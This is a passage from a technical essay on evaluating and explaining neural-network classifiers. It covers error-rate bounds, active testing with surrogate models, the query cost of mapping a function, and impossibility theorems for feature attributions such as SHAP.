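The 3/n limit applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the test inputs. In the two-input example, 47 random points from the whole square have a 95% chance of including at least one error. A million points with x₂ between −1/2 and 1/2 would include no errors and give a limit of 0.0003%, but the error rate over the whole square would still be 6.25%. The calculation also assumes that the labels are correct and that nobody used the test inputs to choose or adjust the network.

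A test without errors does not show where any remaining errors are. An error rate of 0.1% could come from isolated mistakes spread over all kinds of input, or from a network that always fails on one kind of input that makes up 0.1% of the total. These may affect users very differently, because in the second case the same people could encounter every error.

### Dividing the input space into cells

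One way to add some information about location is to divide the input space into cells and estimate the error rate in each. If pᵢ is the probability that an input in use falls in cell i and eᵢ is the error rate there, the overall error rate is

p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₖeₖ.

In the two-input example, let one cell contain the inputs with x₂ between −1/2 and 1/2 and the other contain the rest. The error rate is 0 in the first cell and 1/8 in the second. If 1% of the inputs the classifier receives in use come from the second cell, its overall error rate is 0.125%. If 50% do, the overall rate is 6.25%.

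With this method, a change in use may require only new values of p, without new tests. This works if the inputs within each cell stay similar. If most of the inputs in the second cell moved to its corners near (1/2, 1), its error rate would be well above 1/8.

Smaller cells reduce this problem but need more tests. If 10,000 tests find no errors, the overall error rate is below about 0.03%. If those tests are spread evenly over 100 cells, each cell has only 100 tests, so the error rate in any one cell could be as high as about 3%. If a cell has no tests, its error rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

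Like a full grid of points, cells based on individual pixels are impractical for images, because splitting each pixel's range in two already gives 2⁷⁸⁴ cells for MNIST. Cells for images have to be based on a few features or on known categories, such as the weather in a photograph, so they can hide a failure that depends on some other property.

Cells can also help decide which inputs to label. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) describes earlier work that divides a pool of test inputs into groups by a simple rule and labels random inputs from each. This ensures that a rare group gets some labels, whereas a purely random sample might miss it.

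### Predicting the loss before labelling

*Active testing* goes further by estimating the loss separately for every unlabelled input. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, use a second model, called a surrogate, to predict the correct label. If the surrogate gives label y the probability π(y | x), the expected loss at x is

a(x) = the sum over all labels y of π(y | x) × ℓ(f(x), y).

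If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, a(x) is one minus the surrogate's probability for the class the network predicts. The values of a(x) estimate the error function over the pool of test inputs.

The program is more likely to choose inputs with a high expected loss for people to label. An ordinary average of their losses would make the network look worse than it is, so each loss needs a correction. For N inputs in the pool and M labels in total, the m-th labelled input gets the weight

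v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1],

where q is the probability with which the program chose it. If every remaining input was equally likely, v is 1. With 1,000 inputs, ten labels and a first choice that was twice as likely as average, v is about 0.5, so that loss counts about half as much. The average of the weighted losses is an unbiased estimate of the loss over the pool, provided the program never gives zero probability to an input where the network could be wrong.

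The surrogate is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the network. Kossen and colleagues do not generally recommend using the network as its own surrogate, because the two would always make the same predictions. They suggest combining several networks or using a different kind of model, and retraining the surrogate as new labels arrive. A poor surrogate can make the estimate vary more from one run to the next, but it does not bias the estimate.

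Repeatedly retraining a language model takes a lot of computation. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* by putting a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and not updating the surrogate afterwards. They tested older open models, including Llama 2, on tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. With up to 400 labels, the squared error of the estimated loss was typically 32% lower than with random sampling, which would need about 50% more labels to match it. A surrogate with 7 billion weights also worked well for testing a model with 70 billion.

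One can also estimate the total loss by averaging a(x) over the whole pool. Berrada and colleagues advise against this when the surrogate is crude, because its errors then go directly into the estimate. Weighted sampling instead uses losses computed from real labels.

Since a user would normally run active testing only once, Berrada and colleagues also developed a way to estimate the uncertainty from a single run. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 88% of the time, so they were somewhat too narrow.

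The method did poorly in one case, which used a 70-billion-weight surrogate to test a model of the same size on film reviews. Berrada and colleagues traced the problem to many wrong labels in the data. If both models confidently give the right answer to a review with a wrong label, the expected loss is low and the program seldom chooses that review. When it does, the recorded loss and the correction weight are both high, so a single wrong label can distort the estimate.

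## Does a map of the function explain the classifier?

The case for explaining a classifier by mapping its function has three premises:

1. To explain a classifier is to make its behaviour predictable when the input changes.
2. The complete function settles every such prediction.
3. A finite number of evaluations or calculations can come close enough to the complete function.

*Human-in-the-loop model explanation via verbatim boundary identification in generated neighborhoods* (2021) applies this reasoning to the region around a single input. A program generates similar inputs, runs the classifier on them and colours each by its predicted class. The user then sees the classifier's own boundary instead of a simpler model's approximation of it.

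### The same function from different steps

The two-input network adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂) to ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and subtracts 1. Another network could compute

z = 2 ReLU(x₁ + 1) − 3 + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Both networks give the same score at every input in the square, so maps of their outputs and errors are identical. But they compute the score differently. In the new network, the first unit and the constant add up to 2x₁ − 1, which is positive exactly when x₁ exceeds 1/2, as the correct rule requires. The other two units cause all the mistakes. An engineer could repair the new network by deleting those two units, but deleting units from the original network never produces the correct rule. A map of the function cannot show the engineer which of the two networks they are repairing.

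Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, point out that networks with similar functions do not necessarily have similar weights. They also describe research on recovering a network's weights from its function, apart from differences that leave the function unchanged. Most of that research assumes that the network can be run on an unlimited number of chosen inputs.

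A map does not explain a classifier if explaining means describing its internal steps. The usual reply is that many practical questions concern only behaviour. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) lists some of the questions that people hope explanations will answer, including whether a model relies on an irrelevant artefact in an image. A user can investigate this by changing the artefact and observing the output, without knowing anything about the hidden units.

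Other questions on the list need more than a map. Whether extra layers would improve performance depends on a network that nobody has trained yet. How genetic variants influence disease risk is a question about biology, and a complete map of a network would show only the network's predictions.

### Having the function is not the same as understanding it

The complete function determines every prediction, because f(x) is the output for x. But anyone who can run the network can get the output for any input and so already has the function in this sense, yet they may still find the network's behaviour baffling.

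An explanation therefore has to be simpler than the function. Bordt and colleagues compare explanations to statistics such as an average, which reduces a large data set to one number. They argue that a statistic is useful only if it clearly relates to a question people ask. Error rates and measures of robustness to small changes meet this standard. A low error rate, for example, means that the network will probably classify a new input correctly. Feature attributions, which score how much each input feature contributes to a prediction, do not meet it. Many methods are meant to show which features are important, but their results often conflict, so they cannot all be measuring the same thing.

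Whether a map makes a network predictable to a person is a question for experiments. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) calls a model *simulatable* when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, and sets out four rules for a fair test:

- Test people on different inputs from those that came with explanations.
- Compare their accuracy with their accuracy after seeing examples without explanations.
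- Include enough of the model's mistakes that people cannot succeed by giving the correct label.
- Make people predict every test input, including those for which the explanation is little help.

A second kind of test uses changed versions of the explained inputs, which matches the first premise closely.

The results so far give only limited support to mapping. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit texts as they liked and see how the model's predictions and the explanations changed, but this was not enough for them to learn the function. When they then predicted the model's output on new texts, they did only slightly better than chance, and the explanations did not help. This was true even for a linear model that adds up a weight for each word.

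A test with a simple picture went better. *DIVINE* (2021) showed 20 people points on a plane, coloured by predicted class, and asked them to draw the boundary. Their lines were closer to the true boundary when the ten points shown were chosen by the DIVINE method, which selects varied and influential training examples, than when they were chosen at random. People can therefore read a boundary from a sparse map if the points are well chosen. But this boundary was a straight line in two dimensions, so the experiment gives little idea of how well people would understand the crumpled surface behind a decision map of photographs.

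Other studies showed people displays of classifiers but did not measure how well they could predict the classifiers' outputs. In *MultiCaM-Vis* (2023), 12 graduate students used the display's filters and colours and looked for correct and incorrect cases. They rated its usefulness for finding classification problems at about 4.2 out of 5. In *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (2020), people saw a classifier's current decision boundaries while choosing examples to train it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) measures prediction before and after an explanation, but the explanations are a language model's own words rather than a display.

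None of these experiments tested whether a slice, a decision map or a preimage helps people predict an image classifier's outputs. A fair test would need a control group that sees a similar number of the network's outputs, presented as ordinary examples. Otherwise, any benefit could come from seeing more outputs rather than from their arrangement on a map.

### How many queries a complete map needs

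The number of queries needed to map a whole function depends on how quickly the function can change. Suppose the function has d inputs, each between 0 and 1, and that changing every input by at most t changes the output by at most Lt. We want to know the output everywhere to within ε.

One way is to divide the input space into cubes with sides of 2ε/L and query the centre of each. Every input is within ε/L of a centre along each axis, so its output is within ε of the output there. This takes about

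(L / 2ε)ᵈ

queries.

No other choice of queries can do much better. Suppose someone makes fewer queries than there are cubes, and every answer is 0. Then at least one cube contains no query. The function could rise to ε at the centre of that cube or fall to −ε, so any estimate for the centre is wrong by at least ε in one of these cases. Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help, because all the answers are the same.

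For a probability known to within 0.05, the numbers are:

| Inputs | Queries if L = 1 | Queries if L = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 25,600 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | about 10²² |
| 784 | 10⁷⁸⁴ | about 10¹⁷²⁸ |

The larger value of L is more realistic for an image classifier. If an attack changes each pixel by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels and lowers a probability from 0.99 to 0.5, L must be at least 15.6.

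The problem remains even when we know the network's design and not just a bound on its slope. Berner and colleagues studied ReLU networks with d inputs, a fixed number of layers and up to 3d units per layer. They proved that, to guarantee a given accuracy at every input for every such network, any method needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with d. With 15 inputs, seven layers, no weight larger than 2 and an allowed error of 1/1024, their formula gives more than 10¹⁶⁰ queries. Yet such a network has only about ten thousand weights and biases, so a small file can describe it completely.

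Accuracy on average is much easier to achieve than accuracy at every point. Berner and colleagues note that the number of samples needed for accuracy on average need not grow exponentially with the number of inputs. They also show that a low average error can hide large errors. They trained a network on 1,000 samples of a function with a single input, and its average error was 0.0028 but its largest was 0.19.

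Several assumptions reduce the number of queries. If only three of the 784 inputs affect the output, and the user knows which three, the exponent is 3 instead of 784. With L = 1, mapping the function then takes 1,000 queries.

Mapping a smooth function also takes fewer points. If the slope can change only gradually, straight lines between neighbouring points follow the function closely, and halving the distance between points cuts the largest error to about a quarter. Making the map 100 times more accurate then takes about ten times as many points along each axis, rather than 100 times. The number of points still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and ReLU networks don't meet the smoothness condition because their slope changes suddenly at corners. Stronger assumptions can remove the exponential growth. For example, m queries determine any polynomial in one variable of degree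 less than m.

Access to the weights helps most. In the two-input example, four formulas obtained from the weights give the score exactly everywhere, while finding it to within 0.1 without them takes about 400 queries. For larger networks, verification programs can use the weights to prove statements about whole regions, and reasoning of the kind that Christiano and colleagues study can sometimes use them to estimate average outputs without any samples. But cryptographic results show that a network can contain some kinds of deviant behaviour that no efficient examiner could detect, even with the weights.

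A finite map can therefore approximate the complete function for small networks, on chosen slices of input space, or on average. Approximating an image classifier at every input requires a strong assumption or a proof.

### Feature attribution as an alternative

Feature attribution avoids mapping by giving one number per feature. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied whether these numbers let a user infer how the output changes when a feature changes. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

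- *Completeness*: the attributions add up to the output at the input x minus the average output over a baseline, which is a chosen set of comparison inputs.
- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

Two of the most popular methods have both properties. SHAP uses Shapley values, which ShapDBM also uses to make its decision maps. Integrated Gradients adds up each feature's effect along a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to x.

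If the baseline for the two-input example is the whole square with equal weighting, the average score is −1/3. The SHAP value of x₂ is the average of two changes in the expected score, one from fixing x₂ while x₁ is random and the other from fixing x₂ after x₁ is fixed.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | SHAP value of x₂ | Effect of raising x₂ slightly |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | −0.093 | None |
| (0, 0.53) | 0.002 | Score rises by the same amount |
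| (0.2, 0.9) | 0.309 | Score rises by the same amount |

At the misclassified point (0.2, 0.9), SHAP correctly gives x₂ most of the credit for the high score. But at (0.8, 0), x₂ has a negative SHAP value although moving it anywhere between −0.8 and 0.8 would not change the score. At (0, 0.53), its SHAP value is almost zero although the score is as sensitive to x₂ as at the misclassified point. These values are calculated correctly, but they compare the score with its average over the whole square, so they don't measure how the score changes near a point.

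### Why the theorem holds

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's task as a choice between two descriptions of the network near x, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising this feature lowers the output", based only on the attributions. *Specificity* is the chance that the user recognises the first behaviour, and *sensitivity* is the chance that the user recognises the second. Both are defined for whichever network makes the task hardest.

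The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin and ignoring the network already achieves this limit, with 1/2 for each.

The theorem also assumes that the possible networks are rich enough to include functions that behave in either way near x and consist of a few linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition. Some of the baseline must also lie outside the neighbourhood of x that the user cares about.

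The proof works by building two networks that look the same to the user:

1. Start with a function that depends on one feature. Completeness and linearity make that feature's attribution equal to the output at x minus the average output over the baseline.
2. Fix the function near x so that it rises with the feature.
3. Change its slope farther away. This changes the average, so the attribution can take any chosen value.
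4. Do the same with a function that falls near x, and choose its outer slope to give the same attribution.

The two functions have opposite behaviour near x and identical attributions, so no rule based on the attributions can tell them apart.

This argument does not apply to purely local methods, because nothing far from x affects them. The gradient correctly predicts the effect of small enough changes to x, but in a ReLU network those changes may have to be smaller than one step of pixel brightness.

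### The experiments

The theorem concerns the hardest cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. They used five tabular data sets, such as credit applications and wine measurements, and three image data sets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each data set, they trained ten networks from different random starts and examined 20 test inputs per network.

They set two tasks. In the first, *recourse*, the user wants to know whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. In the second, the user wants to know whether the output is unusually sensitive to a feature. To find the correct answers, they made 20 copies of each input, moved one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on the copies.

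SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input) did much better on some tabular tasks. On images, all the methods performed close to guessing. The image tests treated each pixel as a feature, and a single pixel may have very little effect on the output, so these tests do not show how the methods would perform on larger parts of an image.

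The correct answers in these tests are small maps, each consisting of 20 points on a line through input space. For the tabular data, the SHAP calculation gave a less reliable answer to the same question, even though it averaged over 100 baseline samples and 500 samples of feature subsets.

### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues concluded that users should state their question precisely and then evaluate the network repeatedly to answer it. They proved a guarantee for one such question. Suppose p features can each increase by up to δ, and the user wants to distinguish a network whose output never rises from one whose output rises by at least ε somewhere in that range. The user tries n random changes to the features and reports that the output can rise if any of them raises it.

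This test never gives a false alarm. It can miss a rise, but if the slope is at most L, the output must be above its starting level not only at the highest point but also for a distance of ε/L around it. By their formula, the chance of finding a rise is therefore

1 − (1 − (2ε/(Lδ))ᵖ)ⁿ.

Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, that can each rise by 0.05. The slope is at most 1, and the user wants to detect a rise of 0.01 in the model's output. Each random change then has about a 1 in 9,500 chance of finding it. They say that roughly 20,000 evaluations give a chance of over 90%, though the formula gives about 22,000 evaluations. For a single feature, five evaluations would be enough.

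The formula holds only if the highest point is far enough from the edge of the permitted range. If it is in the corner where every feature has increased by the full 0.05, much of the surrounding cube lies outside the range, and random sampling could need about 22 million evaluations. A regular grid avoids this problem. With three evenly spaced values per feature, every permitted change is less than 0.01 from a grid point along each axis, so 3¹⁰ (59,049) evaluations are certain to find the rise.

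Either method is practical for ten features. For all 784 pixels of a digit, the grid would have about 10³⁷⁴ points. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that the number of queries must grow exponentially with the number of features, however the queries are chosen. Direct evaluation therefore works because the question is narrow, and it does not make a complete map feasible.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

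The main objection to the theorem is that it concerns the worst case, whereas a user has one trained network. Training might favour functions for which attributions are reliable. The theorem does not rule this out, and the poor results on trained networks are evidence only about the data sets and tasks tested.

Bilodeau and colleagues partly answered the objection by studying an average case with functions of one variable, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, the attribution had the opposite sign to the true slope more than a quarter of the time, for a range of baselines. These functions are far simpler than neural networks, so complexity alone does not cause the failures.

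*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) makes a different criticism. It describes the theorem as showing that linear models cannot capture complex ones, which would be unsurprising, and objects that the theorem offers no clear way forward. This description understates the theorem, because the functions in its proof can depend on one feature and have only a few linear pieces. The paper also overlooks the proposal to evaluate the network directly. It does add a useful result, which is that attribution to single features fails even for simple functions when one group of features is correlated, but attribution to whole groups can succeed.

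Correlated features cause another problem when people compare networks. If two features carry nearly the same information, a network from one training run may rely on the first and a network from another run on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such cases no ranking of features can be faithful to each network, stable across equally good networks and complete enough to rank every pair. A map of the function has the same limitation, because it is faithful to one network but changes between training runs.

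SHAP values can still be useful when a user combines many of them correctly. Users commonly average the size of a feature's SHAP values over a data set and discard the feature if the average is small, but this can discard a feature that the function depends on. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives an example of a function on ring-shaped data that clearly depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero at every data point. This is possible because SHAP also evaluates the function outside the ring, and the function's values there can cancel out the feature's effect.

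Bhattacharjee and colleagues repaired the method by shuffling each data column separately, which produces new combinations of feature values. They proved that a feature's SHAP value is zero throughout this extended set exactly when the function does not depend on that feature there. This is consistent with the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which concerns attributions at a single input. The repair works by covering more of the input space, as a map does. But shuffled features can form unrealistic inputs, so a user may keep a feature that has no effect on real data.

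### When an explanation rules something out

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extend the question to other kinds of explanation. They start with every function the classifier could be, given what the user already knows. The user learns the output at one input and then receives an explanation. The explanation is *informative* if it rules out some possible pattern of outputs on a random sample of other inputs.

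| Explanation | Not informative if all the user knows is | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The function is differentiable, even with a limited slope | The slope also changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP | The function is a decision tree of any depth | The tree has a limited depth |
| Rule that usually gives the same class | The function is a decision tree of any depth | The tree has a limited depth, or the rule has no exceptions |
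| Some input with a different class | The function is continuous | It is the nearest such input |

The results showing that a single explanation is not informative also hold for any finite number of explanations (for rules, if they do not overlap). A function from a rich enough class can satisfy each explanation by changing only in a tiny area around the explained input.

The same reasoning applies to maps made from samples. Without a limit on how fast the function can change, even a million coloured points cannot establish the class of the inputs between them. Two entries in the table avoid this problem without assuming that the function is simple. A rule with no exceptions gives the class of every input in a box, and the nearest input of another class shows that everything closer has the original class. Both describe whole regions, as *PREMAP* does when it proves that a polytope lies inside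 a preimage. Günther and colleagues point out that practical programs for finding an input of another class seldom guarantee that it is the nearest, and without this guarantee some closer inputs may also belong to another class.

Günther and colleagues count an explanation only if it rules out a pattern with certainty. A user who accepts a small risk of error can learn more, for example by using random tests to put an upper bound on the overall error rate. Günther and colleagues leave such conclusions to future research, and do the same with text and language models because their framework covers only tabular data.
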